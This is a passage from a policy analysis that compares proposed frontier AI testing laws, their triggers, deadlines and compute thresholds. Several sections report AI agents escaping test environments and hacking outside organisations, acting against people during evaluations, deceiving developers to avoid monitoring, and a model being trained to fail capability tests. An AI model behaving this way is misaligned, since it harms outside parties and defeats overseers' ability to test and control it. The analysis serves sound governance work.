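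Hashim and colleagues write that the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They are right about who would make the final decision on a release, but a statutory licence would also change what happens when officials do nothing. In June, the government had to send a letter to stop Fable 5. Under a licensing law, a developer could not launch a model while its application was pending, even if no official had decided to block it. Such a delay could be worse for the developer than a refusal, because a refusal is an official decision that it can challenge. Refusal would be the law's main sanction, and it would cost most developers far more than a daily fine.

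### OpenAI's blueprint: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework* on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) annotated it clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, under the same main title.

The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. The tests would cover cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without a result.

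Khan concludes that the requirement guarantees testing only for as many models as CAISI can test before the deadline. For example, with a 30-day deadline, three-week tests and two teams, CAISI could test only two of five models submitted by different developers on the same day. Once the deadline passed, the other three developers could lawfully launch their models untested. Developers would also have little reason to answer the testers' questions quickly.

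OpenAI argues that governments need reliable information about frontier models and that no single company should decide the pace of AI. A test without a veto can supply that information, and it would improve on an agreement that a developer can leave. The government could also act on the findings with other powers it already has, as it did with export controls in June. But if it learns on 30 September that Tern is dangerous, it needs a suitable power by 1 October, and the blueprint doesn't provide one.

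The blueprint does contain other sanctions. Developers would face yearly audits by outside firms and liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, and the evaluations would affect which systems federal agencies could buy. Khan points out that the blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its evaluation duties, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on the term. Similarly, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

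The blueprint would copy much of the safety law of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. The most serious objection is that Congress can override a state law in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests, partly with the companies it was evaluating. In the meantime, California's law would no longer apply to these risks and the federal replacement would not yet work. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the updated FRONTIER Act avoid this gap by leaving stronger state laws in place.

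Anthropic published a rival framework eight days after OpenAI's. It modelled testing on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft and would have let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed. By October, after the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's draft bill left that decision to a court.

### Open weights and foreign developers

A rule that applies to every release is harder on open-weight models than on closed ones, even if its wording is neutral. A closed model that can help with cyber-attacks might get approval because its safeguards block such requests. Users could remove those safeguards from an open-weight model, so the regulator would have to judge it by everything it can do. Under a strict standard, the most capable open-weight models might never get approval.

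The difference in treatment follows from a real difference in risk, though supporters of open-source models can fairly object that it would leave advanced AI to a few companies that rent it out. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is less restrictive than a licensing law would be. It expressly covers open-source releases, but seems to require only that the developer submit the model for testing first.

These bills would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3 from China, and an American court could order it to pay $1 million a day but would have little chance of collecting the money. Congress could probably do more by imposing requirements on American companies that host foreign models for their customers, though these would not cover people who run the models on their own computers.

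### What a delay would cost

The White House has warned that heavy regulation in general could slow innovation and weaken the country against China, according to Biometric Update. Blumenthal responds that companies have "rushed to market" with unsafe products, and Hawley says Congress must not let national security "take a back seat to AI". Neither senator addresses how long a test would take, which matters more than whether there is a test.

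UK AISI estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. By that rough measure, a 30-day review would use up at most a quarter of the lead. The developer could also keep training its next model during the review, so it would lose sales rather than technical progress.

Each week of testing before internal use would slow Marlow's research as well as its product, because its engineers want Tern in August to speed up their work. People who think AI research is moving too fast may see this as an advantage, and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth suggest that its sponsors partly agree. Maloy's stated aim is the more modest one of giving companies clear rules.

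If every change to a model needed a new test or approval, customers would have to keep using the flawed version while officials examined the fix, even if the developer had made it quickly. Anthropic, for example, trained Fable 5's new filter in less than three weeks. An approval law should let developers install safety fixes at once and test them afterwards.

### Trade secrets

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department ask developers for their model weights, training data and code. Weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and every extra copy gives spies another place to steal them from. To reduce that risk, the bill requires a secure testing programme, some of it classified, and the department, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, has more experience than most in keeping secrets. Developers may still dislike giving their weights to the department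 because it would also draft the options for nationalising them.

Evaluators working inside the company could run their tests on its machines, so the weights would not have to leave. But they would learn a lot about the company's methods, which would make them useful recruits for a competitor after they left the job. The SAFE AI Act would need rules about where evaluators can work next, like those for officials in other regulated industries.

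OpenAI's blueprint would let developers withhold too much from the public. They would write their own public reports and remove anything covered by security, trade secrets or proprietary information, categories that Khan considers broad enough to "absorb almost anything". The yearly audit would not help, because it checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, not whether its report is complete. Khan suggests that developers file a full version confidentially with a regulator and that someone be responsible for settling disputes over redactions.

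### Whether the government could do the work

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues against simply paying CAISI to run the tests, because the tests do not exist yet. Experts can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they cannot tell when they have done enough to call it safe. The piece predicts that a market for licensed verifiers would attract money and talent to this problem, which now depends on small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce and on whatever access they can negotiate. In defending the FRONTIER Act, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) adds that competition gives private specialists a reason to improve.

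Private verifiers lack the same science, so its absence is only a weak argument for them. It is a stronger argument against any law that requires an official to declare a model safe. A law can avoid requiring that declaration by setting a more specific standard. For example, it could require a model that can break into a defended network to withstand a set number of hours of expert jailbreaking attempts before its developer can sell it. UK AISI already measures both models' ability to break into networks and how long it takes experts to jailbreak them.

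Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers in the country, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. If each developer needed 20 resident evaluators, the government would have to hire 100, about as many people as UK AISI's technical team had after three years. Hiring that many in 18 months would be difficult but not absurd, if Congress funded salaries that could compete with the companies'.

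PBS News described an informal reporting line from CAISI to the White House. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI officials could limit how fast a company develops its models, which would give a president who disliked one developer a strong reason to pressure those officials. The bill would be safer if it gave CAISI's director a fixed term and required published reasons for every limit.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, has proposed tests by both the government and third parties. A committee aide told Roll Call that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security specialists, while third parties could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This is probably the most sensible division because the government holds the secret knowledge,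 although UK AISI has shown that a public body can also test for deception and escape.

### Where the proposals stand

None of the four proposals is close to becoming law. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) shows no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after 29 September 2025, when the Senate sent it to the commerce committee. Hashim and colleagues omit the bill from their list of serious frontier AI bills now under consideration. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking comments on the text. Schiff's bill has been before the Senate for only a few days. OpenAI's blueprint is a company proposal with no formal status. The two bills already introduced face the same 3 January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

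Outside groups are pressing for the stronger versions of these bills. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding standards set by the government, independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act's outline, which followed two months later, matched all three requests.

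*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on negotiations over a Senate bill between the majority leader, John Thune, the commerce committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe ones, and allow companies to challenge a block in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges".

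Cantwell is not part of those talks. Her framework of 7 October would have NIST set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and subject those models to continuous testing. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. The framework has no legislative text, and the aide said the penalties would be decided in discussions with other members. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had backed a bill for voluntary testing standards.

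Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which could return Cantwell to the chair of the commerce committee and put Schiff, Jacobs and Beyer in the majority. President Trump could still veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. So far the new bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act.

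## When testing should be required: the triggers compared

Most of the American bills tie testing to a model's release. This trigger is easy to enforce because a developer can't sell a model in secret, and it lets the evaluator test something close to the finished product. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting at this point, with CAISI or a licensed verifier catching unsafe models before they reach the public. But a test at release can't prevent harm that happens earlier, and its results soon go out of date if the developer keeps changing the model.

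### Eight kinds of trigger

Laws and proposals use eight kinds of trigger, alone or in combination:

- A planned release, when the developer intends to offer the model to outsiders.
- The start of internal deployment, when the developer's own staff begin using the model for their work.
- A threshold, when the model's training compute or its score on a test passes a set figure.
- A substantial modification, when the developer changes the model so much that earlier results no longer describe it.
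- An incident, when the model causes harm or nearly does.
- An expert alert, when a designated group of specialists reports a suspected danger.
- A fixed calendar, when an assessment falls due after a set number of months.
- The evaluator's own choice.

The table also includes two state laws signed in late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Mandate or proposal | What sets off a test or assessment | Who carries it out |
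|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Evaluator's choice, if the developer offers a model | CAISI |
| June 2026 executive order | Planned release of a model above a cyber threshold, if the developer takes part | Federal agencies |
| UK AISI | Evaluator's choice, if the developer agrees | UK AISI |
| EU AI Act | Evaluator's choice, with or without an expert alert | AI Office or experts it hires |
| China's filing rules | Planned release to the public | The company, then officials |
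| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Compute threshold | The company |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Planned release, "extensive" internal use and a quarterly calendar | The company |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Six-monthly calendar, or an official's order | IVO |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Planned release | Energy Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Start of internal deployment and planned release | Government evaluators |
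| MONITOR Act | Planned release | IVO |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Planned release, substantial modification and a calendar | CAISI, with private assessors for the calendar |

No row lists an incident as a trigger. Several of these laws and bills require developers to report incidents, but as far as is known, they let officials decide whether a test follows.

### A model in use before its release

Marlow's engineers start using Tern in August, two months before the launch. A release trigger misses those two months, and a six-monthly calendar might miss them too. An expert alert is unlikely, because outside experts may not know that Tern exists.

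Letting the evaluator choose when to test runs into the same problem. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the AI Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the two state laws, and found that they work in a circular way. Officials can demand information from a developer only once they know it has a covered model, but they need that information to find out. New York's law helps a little by making large developers register with the state's financial regulator, though the register would show only that Marlow exists, not what it is running.

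A compute threshold does better, since Tern passes 10^26 operations over the summer. The threshold is a good trigger for notifying the government, but the government still wouldn't know when the engineers start using the model or for what. MIRI criticises the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Even OpenAI's blueprint accepts that tests at release may not show governments enough, and proposes that private assessors periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments".

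The remaining option is to require a test before internal deployment begins. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A model can do serious harm without leaving the company. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. A customer's chatbot can do neither.
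2. The developer's own checks are not enough. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether companies assess models before internal use as they do before release. This premise is weaker than it was, because OpenAI now describes a check on GPT-6 Astra that could have blocked internal deployment. Outsiders still can't tell how strict such checks are.
3. A test at launch comes too late to undo some of the harm. By October a spy may have stolen Tern's weights, or Tern may have written flawed code that Marlow used to train its next model.
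4. A test at the start would find enough to justify the delay.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Customers want a product that stays the same from week to week, but a company can change an internal system every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough for the company to report. That is a reason to supplement the first test, perhaps with a record of every change that is open to inspectors, but a poor reason to skip it, because the first three premises would still hold.

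The most common objection is that testing would slow research. Suppose Marlow gives its engineers a new version of Tern every month, and each version needs a 30-day test before they can use it. The engineers would always be a month behind the newest version. If the test took four days, as UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra did, they would be four days behind. So the objection is strong if every version needs a long test, but fairly weak if the tests are short.

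Confidentiality is harder to dismiss. A model that speeds up research may be worth more than anything the company sells, and an inspector would learn how the company uses it. Kwon and Casper answer that other industries have solved similar problems. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed plans to the regulator before they begin a trial. These examples show that inspection is possible, but an AI company has much more to lose than a nuclear plant if a competitor learns how it works, because it could lose its lead. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has nonetheless proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

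If a model must be tested before internal use, someone has to define "use". SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to a developer's decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the number of weeks or how much the company relies on the results. A strict definition of "use" would also be circular, since a company has to run a model to test it.

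Kwon and Casper suggest two possible triggers. A law could require testing based on how the company uses the model, for instance if it relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would follow the risk closely, but regulators would depend on what the company tells them. A law could instead require testing once the total computing used to run the model passes a set threshold, which is easier to check.

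If testing is required only after a model has used a set amount of compute, the model could do damage before it is tested. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Tern, with 400 billion parameters, needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. A limit of 10^23 operations would allow about 125 billion tokens. If 500 engineers each used 10 million tokens a day, they would reach the limit after about 25 days. But a single agent with permission to start training runs could do damage on the first day, using very little of that compute.

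Permissions would probably make a better trigger. A company's access controls normally record when it lets a model change working code, start a training run or reach the internet. A law could require a test before the company grants any of these permissions outside a sealed test environment. An engineer who only asks Tern questions would not trigger the requirement.

In the EU, the exclusion for research before release may prevent any such test. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open, while Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

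### An update that makes a released model stronger

In December, two months after the launch, Marlow gives Tern new tools and another round of training. Suppose this makes Tern far better at hacking. A release trigger would not require a new test unless the law treats the update as a new model. A compute trigger would not require one either, because Tern already passed the threshold in the summer. Testing every six months would reveal the change, but perhaps not until May or June.

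A modification trigger is meant for this case, but most existing versions let the developer decide whether a change is big enough to count. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially. The code gives new tools and more computing at the time of use as examples, which fits Tern well. But they must do a new assessment only when they have reasonable grounds to believe their earlier safety case no longer holds. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers write their own criteria for what counts as a substantial change.

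A law could set a figure instead, but its effect would depend on which earlier version each new one is compared with. Suppose a rule requires a new test when a model's success rate on a hacking task rises by at least 10 percentage points. Marlow then releases ten updates to Tern, each of which adds four points, taking it from 40% to 80%. If the rule compares each version with the one before, none of the updates requires a test. If it compares each version with the last one the evaluator tested, the third update requires a test because the total rise has reached 12 points.

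Somebody would have to measure every update, but this can be cheap. Twelve runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price UK AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluator could run a small set of automated tasks on each update and do the full test only if the score jumped. It would need a version of the model without safeguards each time, since a stronger filter could hide a rise in ability.

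### Agents that escape during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked outside organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). That month, agents also acted against real people during one of UK AISI's evaluations.

A release trigger wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the harm happened during testing. A rule requiring more tests wouldn't have prevented it either. A law that doubled the number of hacking tests without changing the test environments would give agents about twice as many chances to escape.

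An inspection of the test environment before the tests began might have helped. A capability threshold could trigger the inspection, but the new model has no score yet, so the law would have to use its predecessor's score. If Marlow's last model could break into a defended network, Marlow should assume that Tern can too, and have someone check the containment before Tern's first hacking test. The same rule should apply to public evaluators.

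An incident trigger leads to testing only after an incident has happened and someone has noticed it. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks what a group of models was doing during cyber tests in the spring. A 72-hour reporting deadline achieves little if the company takes a month to discover the incident.

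There may also be too many incidents to examine. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Reviewing 20,000 episodes at an hour each would take ten people a year. If each one also required a new test, the evaluator would have no time for other work, so only incidents above a minimum level of seriousness should trigger testing.

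Laws and proposals differ on which incidents count. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft of the Great American AI Act, unlike the state laws, allowed an event to count as a critical safety incident without actual harm, which would include near misses. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. OpenAI's blueprint covers incidents "involving deployed models", so it might exclude an escape by a model still in testing. The EU's code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the developer never releases the model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* supports including such breaches, but notes that the code does not bind companies or courts.

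A simpler way to judge seriousness would be to ask whether an agent acted without permission on any system outside its test environment. This would cover escapes that did no damage and escapes from the evaluator's own systems, but not the many cases in which a model only cheated on its task. UK AISI asked METR to review its own incident, and a law could require such outside reviews, because an evaluator shouldn't be the only judge of its own mistakes.

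### How many tests run at once

Each extra trigger adds to the evaluator's work. Suppose a law covers 30 new models a year and each needs 30 days of testing. That is 900 days of testing a year, or about 2.5 tests running at any time on average. Three teams could do the work and would be busy 82% of the time. Even this pace is faster than UK AISI's, which took more than two years to test its first 30 models.

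The average is misleading, though, because models don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrived at random and the evaluator started each test immediately, it would need more than three teams about 24% of the time, and more than five about 4% of the time. Companies often time their launches in response to a competitor's, so the real peaks would probably be higher. If ten developers submitted models on the same day, three teams would finish the first three after 30 days, and the tenth developer would wait 120 days for its result.

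Other triggers change the sum more than bunching does:

| What the law requires for 30 new models a year | Days of testing a year | Average number of tests running |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-day test before release | 900 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus a 30-day test before internal use | 1,800 | 4.9 |
| One test before release, plus a 30-day test for each of four updates | 4,500 | 12.3 |
| One test before release, plus a 5-day test for each of four updates | 1,500 | 4.1 |

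If a team has 20 people, the rule with long tests for updates needs nearly 250 people, before allowing for peaks. The rule with short tests needs about 80, which a body the size of UK AISI could staff. Khan expects the work to grow as versions and internal deployments multiply, and therefore considers a mixture of government and private testers reasonable.

### When the test is late

Some tests will run late, so the law needs a rule for what happens then. It can let the developer launch once the deadline passes (release by default), as OpenAI proposes, or make the developer wait for the result (hold by default), as Chinese companies wait for their filing numbers.

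A mistake harms different people under each rule. If a late test would have found nothing wrong, release by default harms no one, but under hold by default the developer loses sales and customers can't use the product. If the test would have found a serious danger, under release by default the public bears the harm. They had no part in the decision, and the developer may not be able to compensate them.

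Suppose Tern would earn Marlow $3 million a day, so a 30-day hold costs $90 million. If the worst plausible incident would cost $100 billion, the hold is worth it as long as the missing test has more than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of preventing that incident. If the incident would cost $1 billion, the chance has to be more than 9%. A hold is therefore easy to justify for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but hard to justify for a routine update. Including customers' losses would raise both of these minimum chances.

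Khan objects that automatically permitting release when the evaluator is late "inverts the usual precautionary logic", and suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extension would help with an ordinary backlog, but it would help less with a long interruption like UK AISI's pause after the July incident. Under a strict hold, every model that needed the paused tests would have waited about two months because of the evaluator's failure. With release by default after 30 days, a developer that submitted a model on 1 August could have launched it in September without those tests.

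Each rule also gives one side a reason to be slow. Under release by default, the developer can benefit from delaying its answers to the evaluator's questions, so the time limit should pause while the evaluator waits for them. An official who can hold a model indefinitely has a reason to delay, because the official is more likely to be blamed for a bad release than for a long wait. A law could reduce this second problem by letting the developer go to a licensed private tester once an extension has run out.

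The default should also depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. If Marlow keeps Tern on its own servers, it could release the model to a small group of customers at first, after one extension, and withdraw it if the late test went badly. If Marlow plans to publish the weights, it should have to wait for the result, because it could not get them back.

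## Which models should be covered: the definitions compared

Each of these triggers applies only to covered models, so a mandate also needs a definition of a covered model. Lawmakers and officials have used five kinds:

| Definition | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The computing that went into training | The developer, or an auditor with its records | Use more efficient methods, distil a larger model or build on another company's |
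| Measured capability | What the model did in a test | Anyone with enough access to run the test | Test carelessly, or train the model to fail |
| Developer size | Whether the company can afford the duties | Tax officials and financial auditors | Release the model before the revenue arrives |
| Public reach | How many people can use the model | Officials and app stores, roughly | Sell only to businesses, or keep the model in-house |
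| Official designation | Whatever the official considers relevant | Nobody outside, unless the criteria are public | Keep the model out of sight, or lobby |

### Size, reach and designation

Company size is the easiest criterion to check. Under California's SB 53, the heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Affiliates' revenue is counted together, so a company can't avoid these duties by splitting itself up. Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford lawyers and testers, but a poor guide to danger. It also misses a laboratory that spends two years training a model before selling anything, because that laboratory has no revenue yet. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act would miss it too, since they require high revenue as well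 as high spending. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would also consider a company's valuation, the capital it has raised and the number of its AI staff, and would add a separate test of capability.

Covering models by public reach makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice or propaganda, which are roughly the harms China's filing rules address. It works badly for hacking or biological weapons, where one user is enough to cause the harm. A model in testing may also have no public users. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the July attack on Hugging Face quotes a Politico article about two OpenAI models that carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days. OpenAI had released only one of them, so a rule based on public reach would not have covered the other.

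Designation lets an official respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the law was written. Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency's director designates models using a classified cyber threshold, and the European Commission can designate models that fall below its compute threshold. But officials can't designate a model they have never heard of, so designation works better for adding the occasional model that a numerical rule missed than as the main rule.

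### What 10^26 operations covers now

SB 53 contains a good list of criteria for a definition. When California's technology department reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether coverage is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Compute does very well on the first two, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using compute as a first filter. Models above the threshold get further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and the results help decide what precautions they need. The threshold therefore only has to select models for further scrutiny, not determine which ones are dangerous, and a harmless model that crosses it gets one unnecessary test.

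A filter is much less useful if it lets dangerous models through. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes the article as adding that many used "considerably less" and relays a clarification that the 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training.

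SB 53, South Korea's AI Basic Act, the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill all set their threshold at 10^26. Most of the year's models from Anthropic, a leading developer, would therefore fall outside all four definitions. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer in California, because one model above the threshold is enough, and a commenter in the same thread guesses that Fable and Mythos exceeded it. But any duty that applies to each new frontier model would not cover Anthropic's models below the threshold. A developer that kept all its models under 10^26 would not be a frontier developer, however capable those models were.

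Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This matters for the third item on California's list because even outsiders who studied these models closely got the number wrong. A government relying on such estimates might have demanded tests of models that its law didn't cover.

An auditor inside the company could be more accurate. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run, and argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Their proposal is meant to measure how a company divides its computing between research and other work, so the figure may not apply to a single training run. Even if it did, a 6% error would be too large to settle a close case such as Marlow's model Tern, which at 1.04 × 10^26 operations is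 only 4% above the threshold.

### How better methods lower the compute a model needs

The usual way to express progress in training methods is to ask how much less compute a given capability needs each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this by putting 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then relating capability to compute:

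*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability a developer gains by using more compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. If *b* improves by Δ*b* in a year, a developer needs less compute to reach the same *C*, by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). Ho and colleagues found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models and that *k* averaged 0.168, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly sixfold, every year.

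For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, different rates have these effects:

| Yearly saving | Compute needed in one year | Compute needed in two years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 times (alternative measure) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
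| 50 times (top of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The alternative measure follows the models with the best methods for their time, rather than the most capable models.

If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. At the sixfold rate, training an equally capable model would cost about $23 million after one year and $3.9 million after two, even if chips get no cheaper. A company that couldn't raise $139 million might raise $3.9 million from a few investors.

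A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations thus covers a shrinking share of dangerous models. In two years, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations would be about as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10^27 today. Matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would then require only 1/36 as many.

A threshold that can only rise makes this worse, and there will be pressure to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, concludes that any regulation based on compute must either cope with many models or raise its threshold over time. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the threshold to 10^27 to keep the list short, but couldn't lower it again if that proved to be a mistake. If the increase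 happened in two years, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today could then be trained with 1/360 of the threshold compute.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to examine the newest models because nobody yet knows what they can do, it is reasonable to raise the threshold as training runs grow. If the aim is to catch any model that can help someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as such models take less compute to train, because the pathogen remains just as dangerous. A single threshold can't serve both aims, and Kaplan's figures suggest that 10^26 is already failing at the first as well.

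### How far to trust the sixfold estimate

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure *k* in only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, and got yearly savings of 4, 5 or 20 times, depending on the family. They suspect that the highest figure is wrong but found no strong reason to discard it.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to explain why that may be false. A technique might cut the compute for a run of 10^20 operations by about 10%, but for a run of 10^25 by 75%. A small company would then benefit less than the sixfold figure implies. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of the calculation, and distillation is one of the main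 ways small companies catch up. Their scale also averages many benchmarks, with a bias towards mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed for a given level of hacking ability could fall at a different rate.

The data ends in 2025, and the trend seems to have changed since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen text after the main training run but before any refinement. The models' errors have been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of this, so methods aren't necessarily improving seven times faster, but it is a reason to doubt that six is too high.

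Lawmakers don't need the exact rate. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it. The threshold would keep covering the same capabilities only if methods had nearly stopped improving.

### Lowering the threshold

The threshold could be set lower. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry systemic risk, and the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October reportedly used the same figure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs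 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he later said that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

Sacks is right about start-ups. At the prices above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many of them can raise. The comparison with leading models is weaker, because by Kaplan's figures most of this year's Claude models used no more than ten times that many operations, though other companies' largest models may well have used 10^27.

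The burden of a low threshold depends mostly on what companies must do once they cross it. Sacks's complaint would be fair if every company with a model above 10^25 FLOP had to hire a licensed verifier and wait for approval. But if companies only had to report the model and let an evaluator run a few automated tests, the cost would be trivial compared with that of the training run.

California may soon go further. In November its government operations agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Without a threshold, no company could avoid the rules by staying below it, but thousands of companies that build harmless products would have to prove that their products are harmless. The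 detailed rules would still need some way to sort companies.

Someone also has to be able to change the figure quickly. SB 53 requires the technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a separate California Assembly analysis. The department stopped taking public comments for its first review six months before Kaplan published Anthropic's figures.

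### Capability tests and the problem of circularity

A definition based on capability directly addresses the risks the law is meant to reduce. A model that can break into a defended network is covered, regardless of how much compute it took, who made it or whether it is a copy of another model.

Pretraining loss, the prediction error after the main training run, is cheaper to measure than capability, but models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

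OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use pretraining loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how fast they advance. As a legal definition, loss would have one clear advantage over compute because it improves when methods improve, so a developer couldn't avoid coverage by training more efficiently. But it would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as near equals. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which a rival can't use and a regulator would have to request.

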